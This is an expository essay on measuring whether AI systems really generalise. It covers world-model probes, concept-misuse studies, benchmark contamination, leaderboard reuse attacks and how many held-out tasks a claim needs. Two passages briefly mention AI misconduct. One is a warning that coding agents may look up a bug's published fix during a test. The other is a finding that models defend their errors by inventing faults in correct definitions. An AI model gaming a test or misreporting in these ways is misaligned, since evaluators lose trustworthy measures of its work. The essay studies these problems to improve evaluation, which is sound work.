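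This knowledge was still useful elsewhere. After further training to judge which colour had more discs, a model already trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the same kind of network without that earlier training. Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-journey taxi model also groups places with the same legal moves while keeping an accurate map. This grouping can even help, because a model that confuses two intersections with the same exits will still make a legal turn.

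### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

In the same 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that predicts the movements of planets learns Newton's law of gravity. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems, and its predictions for new ones had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further on examples of the gravitational force on a planet. If it had learned Newton's law, it should have needed little of this training to predict the remaining forces. But its force predictions were poor, and a program that searches for formulas found a different law in them for each of five samples of solar systems. In one of these laws, the force didn't depend on distance. When the team gave a simple predictor the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law every time.

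The team also ran a small test on OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most predictions were poor. But the instructions didn't identify the numbers as forces, and these models date from 2025, so the result is weak evidence of whether current systems can use physics they have read about.

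*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the original failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training, neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two arbitrary words. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead and added noise to the training data to make the model less sensitive to its own small errors.

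Their models learned different things depending on how many past positions they were given. A model given the previous 100 positions encoded the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly in its internal activity, with an $R^2$ of about 0.998, but encoded the force less well, at about 0.9. A model given only two positions encoded the force almost perfectly instead. The first kind of model resembles Johannes Kepler's description of orbits as ellipses, and the second resembles Newton's explanation of them by a force.

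The ellipse model predicted more accurately, so a tester looking only at that score would prefer the model that knew less about gravity. But fitting an ellipse still uses real structure in the orbits, and Kepler understood a good deal about orbits without Newton's law. A system's failure to find one particular law is therefore weak evidence that it understands nothing. A planet passing close to a second star would be a better test, because its path would no longer be an ellipse but Newton's law would still apply. Liu and colleagues expect force-based models to do better in unfamiliar cases like this, but they didn't test it. Their problem was also easier than the original, because all their planets orbited identical stars, so the force depended only on position.

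### Models that define a concept and misuse it

Exams work for people partly because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make that mistake in every haiku, so a few questions can expose it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same exam may not work for an AI system that misunderstands in other ways. The paper names the resulting false impression of understanding after Potemkin villages, the fake settlements supposedly built to impress a Russian empress.

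"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, and then had to use the ones they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the time when producing an example and 40% when editing one. When asked whether something was an example, they were wrong about 28% of the time, which the paper reports as 55% on a scale where 100% means guessing. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a line that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't.

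The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that students also memorise definitions and pass exams without deep understanding. That is a good reason not to treat a correct definition as proof of understanding. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer the objection by also requiring a model to use a concept correctly several times before crediting it with understanding. Models that met this stricter requirement did only modestly better on further questions.

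Models that reason before answering were sometimes more consistent. When each model wrote an example or non-example and later judged it, GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini about 1.5%. But o3-mini did much worse when grading its own answers, some deliberately wrong, to exam-style questions.

Related problems persist in some newer models. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 failed to recognise correct definitions for at least a quarter of terms, and that models often justified these mistakes by inventing faults in the definitions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compared how well models judge possible answers with how well they list all the acceptable ones. On one kind of problem, with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1 scored 0.26 lower at listing than at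 judging, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.08 lower. People also find it easier to recognise an answer than to think of every answer, so this gap alone isn't a sign of fake understanding.

### PotARCin: five uses of one rule

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the same idea to the coloured-grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. A model that has worked out a puzzle's hidden rule should be able to do more than fill in one grid. PotARCin therefore tests five other uses of the rule:

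- *Definition*: write a program that carries out the rule.
- *Classification*: judge whether each of five pairs of grids follows it.
- *Generation*: make a new pair that follows it.
- *Editing*: repair a pair that breaks it.
- *Inversion*: work backwards from an output to a possible input.

Beger and colleagues tested five models on 400 public puzzles, mostly with low reasoning effort. GPT-5.4 solved 84.2% in the normal way, but passed all five additional tests on only 46.6%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 89.1% to 58.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 87.6% to 37.6%. Kimi K2.5 solved the fewest original puzzles, 63.4%, but passed all five tests on 38.6%, about the same as Claude. On 50 new handmade puzzles, no model passed all five tests on more than 8%.

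Some of this drop comes from multiplying probabilities. A model that passes each of five independent tests 90% of the time passes all five only 59% of the time. The models passed all five more often than this kind of calculation predicts, because an easy puzzle tends to be easy in every form.

Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test, leaving out those with the simplest rules, and created ten new versions of the tests for each puzzle. GPT-5.4 failed at least one version on 15 of the 20. Each version gave it several chances to fail, and although it was unreliable, it passed most of the individual tests. Its program for the rule never failed, and it passed 92% of the classification tests, 83.5% of the generation tests, 94.5% of the editing tests and 91% of the inversion tests.

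Beger and colleagues also argue that the models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model's program was right but its answer to another test was wrong, the two agreed only 21.1% of the time. Low agreement is expected here, because a correct program will almost always disagree with a wrong answer. It is more useful to measure how often a model with a correct program goes wrong elsewhere. By the team's counts, GPT-5.4 did so on the public puzzles in 3% of individual classification judgments, 18% of generation tests and 13% of inversion tests. These are real failures to use a known rule, but they are much less common than the 21.1% figure suggests.

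More reasoning would probably reduce these failures. When the team removed Claude's thinking budget, its success on all five tests fell from 37.6% to 21.8%. GPT-5.4 is also far weaker than the models that later mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, warns that studies often describe older or cheaper models, or omit important settings. It adds that a finding isn't wrong just because the model tested was behind the frontier. Only repeating PotARCin on models such as GPT-6.2 Astra, with more reasoning, would settle whether they have the same weakness.

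### Would people pass the same checks?

Psychologists use *construct validity* to mean how well a test measures the concept it claims to measure. A driving test may predict accidents well but be a poor measure of how much someone knows about engines. The taxi test is a valid measure of whether a system can find routes without detours, but not of whether it has a map. Similarly, solving an ARC puzzle once shows that a system can produce that grid, but is weaker evidence that it knows the rule.

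In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models, and that many either did not define the ability they were meant to measure or used a disputed definition. So even if every question in a "reasoning" benchmark is new, it can be unclear what a high score means.

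Failing a check can't show that a system lacks understanding if people who clearly understand the same thing also fail it. Mancoridis and colleagues judged from examples that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the models' mistakes, but they didn't measure this. Beger and colleagues checked only that, for each new puzzle, at least one team member other than the puzzle's author could solve it in the normal way. Nobody has reported how people do on all five PotARCin tests.

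An earlier study collected wrong answers from people for 374 of the 400 original public puzzles. Suppose someone knows a rule but makes a careless mistake on 2% of checks. If each of the four tests that varied in the GPT-5.4 experiment counts as one check, ten versions of a puzzle give 40 checks. This person would have a $0.98^{40}$, or 45%, chance of passing them all, and would fail at least one version on about 11 of 20 puzzles. GPT-5.4's result of 15 is worse, but the gap from human performance is much smaller than a comparison with zero would suggest.

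People can also be inconsistent about everyday physics. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gives the example of soup on a stove that someone has turned on. People and language models both say the soup gets warmer, but when it is on a table, both often fail to say it gets colder. Inattention can't fully explain these mistakes because their pattern is too consistent.

The taxi test is unusually hard for people too. A driver can see whether a street exists, but the model has to give directions from memory. Many people who know Manhattan well would lose their place after 60 turns. But they would probably recover from a single detour near the start, which the shortest-route model often failed to do. People would also find it easy to write a line in an ABAB rhyme scheme after explaining one. Failures on these two tasks are better evidence of missing understanding than an occasional slip in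 40 checks, but we would have to test people on the same tasks to know how much better.

### What to add to a zero-shot test

A high score on unseen tasks has at least three possible explanations. The system may rely on shortcuts that happen to work on those tasks. It may have an accurate model but use it unreliably, like the random-journey taxi model. Or it may have an accurate model and use it well. The following additions would help tell them apart.

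| Addition | If the system uses shortcuts | If it uses an accurate model unreliably | If it uses an accurate model well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants in which a likely shortcut fails | It fails most of them | It fails some, especially in unusual conditions | It passes nearly all |
| An explanation that makes checkable predictions | Predictions fail on the variants | Predictions are right, but its actions sometimes aren't | Predictions and actions are both right |
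| An intervention that changes one fact inside the system | Behaviour doesn't change in a sensible way | Behaviour usually changes to match | Behaviour changes to match |
| An intervention that strengthens the correct fact | Little improvement | Fewer mistakes | Few mistakes left to correct |

*Variants* are the easiest to add, and a tester can use them on any system. They should change what the right action is, because changing only the colour of the engine or the names in a question will miss many shortcuts. Varying the kind of question also helps. In PotARCin, asking GPT-5.4 to use a rule in five different ways exposed a failure 25.5% of the time, compared with 20.2% for five tests of one kind. This modest gain requires no extra tests.

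Explanations are useful only if a tester could show them to be wrong. A language model may have read hundreds of definitions of a haiku, so a correct definition is little evidence of understanding. A program the model writes to carry out a rule is better, because the tester can run it on new cases and compare the results with the model's own answers. For the V6, the tester could ask the system to predict the effects of deliberate faults that no manual describes. Even then, correct predictions don't show that the system used the same knowledge when it rebuilt the engine.

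*Probes* of a network's internal activity can reveal a model that is not evident from its behaviour. They would also expose Block's machine, which contains only a list of conversations. But a probe can find information that the network never uses, and researchers have to know what to look for. Liu and colleagues could search for forces and ellipses because physicists had already described them. Nobody has an equally complete description of what a mechanic knows about engines.

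*Interventions* test whether a system uses what it represents internally, and they provide the strongest evidence in this debate. Changing Othello-GPT's internal record of a disc changed its moves, and changing the recorded position of the taxi changed its next turn. For the engine, researchers could try to find where the system records that a camshaft is one tooth late, change that record, and see whether the system tries to correct a fault that isn't there. This requires access to the network's internal activity, which companies rarely give outsiders for their best models. Even with access, interventions are much easier on a small model of one game than on a system that controls two robot arms.

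## How can we tell that a task was unseen?

If a model was trained on web data, its developers may wrongly believe that a test task is new to it. How much this matters depends on how closely the training data resembles the task.

### Four degrees of novelty

Suppose a tester asks a system why a particular V6 won't start. The training data might contain the *exact item*, such as a forum post that describes this fault and its cause in the same words. It might contain a *paraphrase*, such as a post about the same engine sold under another brand. It might contain only the *same kind of task*, such as descriptions of thousands of other engines that wouldn't start. Or it might contain nothing about engines and only the *underlying principle*, such as accounts of people tracing faults in heating systems one stage at a time. With each successive case, the question is unseen in a stronger sense.

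Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, studied *semantic duplicates*, which are training examples that look different from a test item but teach a model enough to solve it. For instance, one programming problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, contains a different program that does this under another name. The team searched 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text and all its later training data, and found semantic duplicates of every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and of 76% of the problems in a harder set from the CodeForces competitions.

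They then trained Olmo 3 on semantic duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems set in short stories. Accuracy on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, about as much as after training on exact copies. In a test with duplicates as common as they seem to be in real training data, three models gained 10 to 11 points on items without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of that gain arose because the comparison model got worse during training.

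Spiesberger and colleagues call such gains *shallow generalisation* if they extend to new items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The gains on MuSR fit this description, but the evidence is weak because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark. Training on duplicates of MBPP problems had a broader effect, since it also raised the model's score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55% to 67%.

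### Searching for copies

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meanings. Outsiders can rarely do this because few companies publish their training data.

Simpler searches can miss most duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues tested the filters described by the developers of GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3 on the duplicates they had found, and none removed more than 6.5% of them. Developers can also miss exact copies. Olmo 3's developers had reported a score on ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, but the model's reinforcement learning data contained at least 49.5% of it. They have since fixed the error.

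A tester who can't see the training data can still check whether a model reproduces the test from memory. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment on four base models, models trained to continue text but not yet to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. It also copied a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek's model reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of OpenBookQA.

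Reciting a question is strong evidence that the model has seen it, but doesn't show how much seeing it raised the score. When the researchers marked every recited item wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh, because the model might have solved some of those items anyway. The published figures imply that ERNIE correctly answered about 92% of the recited GSM8K problems and about 86% of the rest, compared with 99% and 97% for OpenBookQA. Either seeing the questions added only a few points, or the model had also seen many of the questions it didn't recite.

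A model's work can also reveal that it knows how a test is marked. In one music task, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that a hidden test checks, although its instructions didn't mention them. An automatic judge found similar hidden requirements in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. Contamination is a likely explanation, but a more capable model might also be better at guessing what a test would check.

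### Comparing old, new and altered items

If a model has memorised an old test, it should do worse on new items of the same kind. *CoEval* (2026) tested this with a tiny model trained to memorise 200 public science questions. The tiny model scored 100% on those questions and 74% on 100 fresh ones, while GPT-4o mini scored 84.5% and 81%. Memorisation explains only 16 points of the tiny model's 26-point drop. It had already done 10 points worse on the fresh questions before it memorised anything, so they were probably harder.

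Researchers found the same problem when they built new versions of two image tests, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14% on ImageNet, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of this to differences between the old and new images. An item's age is also an imperfect guide to whether a model has seen it. In *AssayBench* (2026), which tests predictions about biological experiments, Gemini 3 Pro seemed to do better on older experiments, but how often the experiments had been cited largely explained the difference.

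A tester can instead alter a known test. In *VeRA* (2026), 16 models attempted fresh versions of existing maths problems. Average accuracy on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam, fell by 14.2 points, about twice as much as on the 2025 exam. Accuracy on a less familiar set fell by only about one point when its problems were rewritten in the same way, so the rewriting alone probably didn't cause the larger drops.

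Models can score lower on altered copies of tasks even when the benchmark is new. *DeepSWE* (Shi, 2026) describes 113 original software tasks with no published solutions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports results on 89 of these tasks after small changes to their requirements or starting code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. The models may have been fitted too closely to the original tasks, but without a control like VeRA's we can't rule out that the altered tasks were harder.

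Rewording questions without changing their meaning can also cut models' average performance by up to about 21%, according to *Brittlebench* (2026). But a model that has trained on many paraphrases may do well on an altered copy because the alteration is familiar too. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) acknowledges that its altered programs can't always distinguish memorisation from generalisation, and *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable detection method. The task must also remain unseen during the test. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, warns that an agent with internet access may look up the published fix for an old bug.

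### Practising for the test

A developer can prepare a model for a test without using any of the test's items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this *training on the test task*. A developer might add questions in the test's format to the training data, or choose whichever collection of text leads to a higher score. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that keeps only the tenth of the training text most similar to benchmark examples. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider such practices acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but argue that they distort comparisons.

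They compared 56 language models with up to 70 billion parameters. With the same amount of training compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and 19 points on GSM8K. The team then trained every model on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 maths problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, the newer models no longer had a significant lead. Models also moved an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking, and one moved 21. In the MMLU ranking, the average move was 4.8 places and the largest was 16.

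The newer models' advantage on MMLU seems to have come mainly from being better at multiple choice. Two other benchmarks are usually scored by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without listing the options. Newer models had no clear lead when tested this way. When the team listed the options as MMLU does, the newer models had a large lead, which disappeared once the older and newer models had equal practice.

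Later studies support the correction but show how much it depends on the practice data. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) found that equal practice makes similar benchmarks rank models more consistently. But *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) found that one small model's score on a maths test varied by more than 16 points depending on the practice data.

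Wang and Heckel's alternative needs only one solved example. The model then practises on the test questions without seeing the answers, and receives a reward when its answer to a question matches the one it gives most often. Before this practice, models with special training in mathematics led their base model by 27 points on average. Afterwards, the lead almost vanished. One model that had learned from a stronger model's output kept its advantage, which suggests that it had gained more than familiarity with the test.

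Equal practice is a good way to compare models, but it measures how well they do after a chance to learn the task rather than their zero-shot performance. It may also remove real differences between them, since 600,000 maths problems probably teach some maths as well as the format. To test how a model copes with an unfamiliar kind of task, a tester would have to find out how much practice it had before the test, and developers rarely publish enough detail.

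### Tasks that are new to the developers too

A system's developers may have known about a task even when it is new to the system. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet distinguishes *system-centric generalisation*, which is success on situations new to the system, from *developer-aware generalisation*, which requires that the situations also be new to its developers.

Chollet gives the example of ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Its developer, Thomas Evans, already knew what such puzzles were like and could program a general method for solving them. Chollet argues that in cases like this the developer, rather than the program, solves the test. Designers of intelligence tests assume that people haven't practised for them, and this assumption is much harder to enforce for machines.

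The same could happen with the V6. An engineer who knows it will be in the test could write a routine for removing a manifold from between two rows of cylinders, without showing the system a V6. The attempt would still be zero-shot, but the engineer would have solved one of the hardest parts of the task in advance. The routine might be in the harness or the instructions instead of the model, so a test of developer-aware generalisation must keep the tasks secret until all three are finished. ARC-AGI-3's private games partly meet this standard, because developers haven't seen the games but do know their format.

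### How a secret test wears out

Even a secret test becomes less reliable if a company keeps trying new versions of its system on it, because the version with the highest score was probably lucky as well as good. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) simulated this for Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by people's votes between their answers. In the simulation, testing ten versions privately and publishing only the best added about 100 points to the highest score.

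The problem gets worse when developers use each score to decide what to try next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that the usual statistical guarantees assume a model is independent of the test items. That assumption fails once a developer chooses a model based on earlier scores on those items.

To see how much it matters, take a test with $n$ items drawn independently, and suppose a developer fixes $k$ models before seeing any scores. The probability that at least one score differs from that model's true success rate by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most

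$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

With 4,000 yes-or-no items, this guarantees with 95% confidence that the scores of about 12 million models are all within 5 points of their true values.

Now suppose the developer can use the scores to choose another submission. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that works without any ability to answer the questions:

1. Submit random answers to all 4,000 questions, and do this 200 times.
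2. Keep the submissions that score at least 50%. There will be about 100 of them, with an average of about 25 more correct answers than the 2,000 expected by chance.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept submissions gave.

Each kept submission is only slightly better than chance on these questions, but a majority vote adds up the small advantages. The final submission scores about 55%, although it would get only 50% on new questions. About 200 scores are enough to inflate the result by 5 points, even though the test could have reliably scored 12 million models chosen in advance. The false gain grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$, so on a test with 400 questions, only about 20 such submissions would produce the same inflation.

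A tester can reuse a secret test for longer by giving less feedback. Dwork and colleagues propose comparing a model's score on the developer's own data with its score on the secret test. If the two are close, the developer learns only that. Otherwise, the developer receives the test score with random noise added. With $n$ test items, the number of questions this method can answer grows exponentially with $n$, as long as the two scores are not close in at most roughly $n^2$ cases.

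Blum and Hardt's own solution, the Ladder, announces a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 5 points, it can announce only about 20 improvements, however many models the developer submits. Its worst-case guarantee is loose, since even the best margin only limits the error to about 21 points for 200 submissions to a test of 4,000 items. In their experiment with the attack, however, the Ladder's error stayed small. Developers can also open extra accounts, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items the Ladder needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

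Ordinary development usually does much less damage than a deliberate attack. Blum and Hardt examined a contest on the machine learning competition website Kaggle and found little overfitting after 1,785 submissions. They suggest that developers who respond only to clear improvements are in effect using the Ladder. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) notes that questions with many possible answers also make the scores harder to exploit.

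This reassurance is weaker for a battery that reports a separate score for each benchmark, because many different models can each be the best at something, so developers learn more from the results. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, prove that the test size needed in the worst case grows only with $\log k$ if the number of scores per model is fixed, but with $\sqrt{k}$ if that number is at least proportional to $\log k$.

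Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks, using between 2,048 and 32,768 submissions. In one version, the attacker saw a submission's separate scores whenever no earlier submission had beaten it on all of them. It then reached first place on the reused items but not on fresh ones in 95% of trials. When it saw only the overall scores that set a new record, this happened in 49% of trials. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development causes such errors. Still, a battery meant to measure generality has to cover many abilities, so its organisers should be careful about publishing every separate score.

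### What it costs to keep tasks unseen

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Outsiders can't check the tasks for mistakes | Repeated use wears it out |
| Tasks written after training ends | Someone has to keep writing new tasks | New tasks may rely on old material |
| Procedural generation | Building and checking the program that makes the tasks | The tasks may all be of one kind |
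| Single-use test | Every evaluation needs a complete new set | Sets may differ in difficulty |
| Third-party custody | Paying for an independent organisation | Secure storage doesn't prevent wear |

If a task is written after a model's training ends, the training data can't contain an exact copy of it. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, for example, collect recently released questions and programming problems, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) measures how well models predict newly published text. But *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) warns that a new question may come from a source the model has already read. The solution to a fault invented last week for the V6, for instance, may be in a ten-year-old workshop manual.

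Procedural generation makes it easy to produce more items, but not more kinds of task, and a developer could write a program like the tester's and train a model on its output. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that leading models were much worse at guessing hidden parts of newly generated problems than of problems from older benchmarks. This suggests that generation reduces contamination from exact copies, but doesn't show that the problems require unfamiliar reasoning.

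An independent custodian can stop a company from reading the tasks in advance or choosing which scores to publish. However, a company usually runs a commercial model on its own servers, so it could record the tasks during the test unless it lets the custodian run the model elsewhere. The strongest protection, and the most expensive, is for an independent organisation to write the tasks after training ends and use them only once.

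Suppose a definition of AGI requires 1,000 unseen tasks, and each takes a specialist two days to write, check and try out on people. One set would take about nine person-years. If four companies each release four models a year at different times, testing them all would require 16 sets, or about 145 person-years annually. Testing several models on the same day would reduce this, because they could share a set before any developer saw the results.

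Large AI companies could afford that. Finding new kinds of task is harder, because developers can train on any kind that appeared in an earlier test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that how informative a benchmark score is depends partly on the benchmark's age and exposure. If last year's tests included V6 engines, this year's systems may have practised on hundreds, which would make a new V6 a much weaker test of how they handle something unfamiliar.

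## How many held-out tasks would be enough?

If a system passes 59 held-out tasks in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that it would fail on fewer than 5% of all tasks of that kind. This holds only if the tasks are independent and randomly sampled, and such a sample may be hard to find for general ability. If the tasks are closely related, even 1,000 of them can provide less evidence than 59 independent ones. The number needed also depends heavily on the claim. Showing with the same confidence that a system fails on fewer than one task in a thousand takes almost 3,000 independent tasks with no failures.

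### Passing every task

Suppose a system fails on a share $\varepsilon$ of the tasks in some distribution. A tester draws $n$ of them at random and allows one attempt at each. The chance that the system passes them all is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. A system that fails on 5% of tasks would pass ten in a row about 60% of the time, so ten passes are weak evidence that a system does better than that. To be 95% confident that the failure share is below $\varepsilon$, the tester needs enough tasks that a system with exactly that failure share would pass them all no more than 5% of the time:

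$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

This gives 29 tasks for a failure share of 10%, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Rebuilding the V6 is a single task, so by the same formula, success rules out only failure shares above 95%.

Since $\ln 0.05$ is close to $-3$, dividing 3 by the failure share gives nearly the same answers. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the underlying bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalised it in 1983. Kaur applies it to safety tests, where a failure is a harmful answer.

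The chance that a system that passes is good enough depends on how common good systems are, so it can be well below the test's 95% confidence level. Suppose that one system in ten succeeds on 99% of tasks and the other nine succeed on exactly 95%. The good system has a 55% chance of passing all 59 tasks, and each of the others has just under a 5% chance. Because there are nine times as many of the others, they will make up about 44% of the systems that pass.

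A perfect record also provides little evidence for distinguishing between two very low failure rates. In an example from Kaur, a tester wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers 0.1% or 0.05% of the time. After 520 trials without a harmful answer, the odds that the higher rate is correct are still 77% of what they were before the test.

### Allowing a few failures

A good system can easily fail the 59-task test. A system that succeeds on 99% of tasks has about a 45% chance of failing at least one of the 59. A person who can do 90% of the tasks would pass all 59 about once in 500 tries, so for tasks on which people make mistakes, requiring a perfect record is a much higher standard than matching people.

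A longer test can allow some failures and still support the same claim. If one failure is allowed, the test needs 93 tasks instead of 59, and the 99% system fails it 24% of the time. If four are allowed, the test needs 181 tasks, and that system fails less than 4% of the time. If a specialist needs two days to prepare each task, the 122 extra tasks would take about a year of work, which seems worthwhile to avoid rejecting nearly half of the good systems.

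The tester has to choose the rule before testing starts. Suppose the tester plans a 59-task test, sees one failure, and adds 34 tasks to reach the 93-task test. A system that succeeds on exactly 95% of tasks then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from just under 5% to 7.5%.

### Estimating an average score

Some claims concern an average, such as "the system scores 70% on tasks of this kind". To put the measured average within $t$ of the true one with 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the bound for models chosen in advance of a test, requires

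$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2t^2}$$

For an error of 5 points, Hoeffding's bound gives 738 tasks, more than twelve times as many as the 59-task test. The number is larger because the bound has to hold whatever the true average is, including near 50%, where luck affects the score most. A perfect record on 59 tasks leaves much less room for luck. The bound is also cautious, and the approximation pollsters use gives 385 tasks in the worst case.

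The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks, so getting within 1 point instead of 5 takes 25 times as many tasks, or 18,445 by Hoeffding's bound.

### Why 1,000 tasks can be worth 33

All these figures assume that the result on one task tells you nothing about luck on the next. Tasks from the same benchmark usually break this assumption. A system that misreads one maker's diagrams, for example, may fail on all of that maker's engines. If $n$ tasks come in benchmarks of $m$ tasks each, and results within a benchmark have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective sample size is

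$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

The denominator is called the *design effect*. With ten benchmarks of 100 tasks each and a correlation of 0.3, it is 30.7, so the 1,000 tasks provide about as much information as 33 independent ones.

| Benchmarks | Tasks in each | Total tasks | Effective sample size at $\rho = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 27 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 33 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 33 |
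| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 64 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 270 |

Going from 100 tasks to 10,000 in the same ten benchmarks adds the equivalent of only about six independent tasks. Spreading 1,000 tasks over 100 benchmarks instead of ten multiplies the effective sample size by eight. The benchmarks must also differ from one another, and covering many subjects doesn't guarantee that. *BenchScope* (2026) finds that the 14 disciplines in the exam MMLU-Pro provide little more than one independent signal.

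If a system passed all 1,000 tasks, a tester who treated them as independent would conclude that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of tasks. Treating them as 33 independent tasks raises that limit to about 9%. The second figure is rough because the formula describes the precision of an average, not the chance of a perfect record. A perfect record also contains no variation from which to estimate the correlation, so the tester has to estimate it from other systems that sometimes fail.

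In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) generated 5,180 questions about machine maintenance from only 118 rules written by experts, or about 44 per rule. Each question describes a fault in equipment such as a boiler or an air-handling unit and asks what a technician should do. They found strong clustering, with a correlation of about 0.9 within each rule, and from this calculated an effective sample size of about 130.

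That figure may be too low. When De Silva and colleagues recalculated their error margins with the rule as the unit, the margins became 3.2 times as wide, about what 500 independent questions would give. By either estimate, the effective sample size is less than 10% of the number of questions. If the top two models were equally good, the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one between them was 15% in a test that treated every question as independent, and 51% in a test that used the rule as the unit.

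Clustering is common in language-model tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error, the typical size of the error in an average score, about three times as large, so the questions give the same precision as roughly 1,000 independent ones. The standard error nearly doubled on MGSM, which translates 250 maths problems into several languages, but grew by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. The size of the correction therefore has to be estimated from data.

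Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion about rankings in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*. They analysed 29,923 attempts by 54 models at nine benchmarks for AI agents, and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely a ranking of models would agree with one based on every comparable task. Spreading a fixed number of tasks across all nine benchmarks instead of one raised the projected agreement from 0.44 to 0.75. Adding unlimited tasks to one benchmark would have raised it by at most about 0.10.

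Most of the remaining uncertainty in those single-benchmark rankings came from the harness, because each model had been tested in only a few harnesses. Hardy and colleagues estimate reliabilities of 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and harness, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Testers therefore need a sample of tasks to support a claim about GPT-6.2 Astra in a particular harness, and a sample of harnesses as well to support a claim about the model itself.

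### Noise in each task's score

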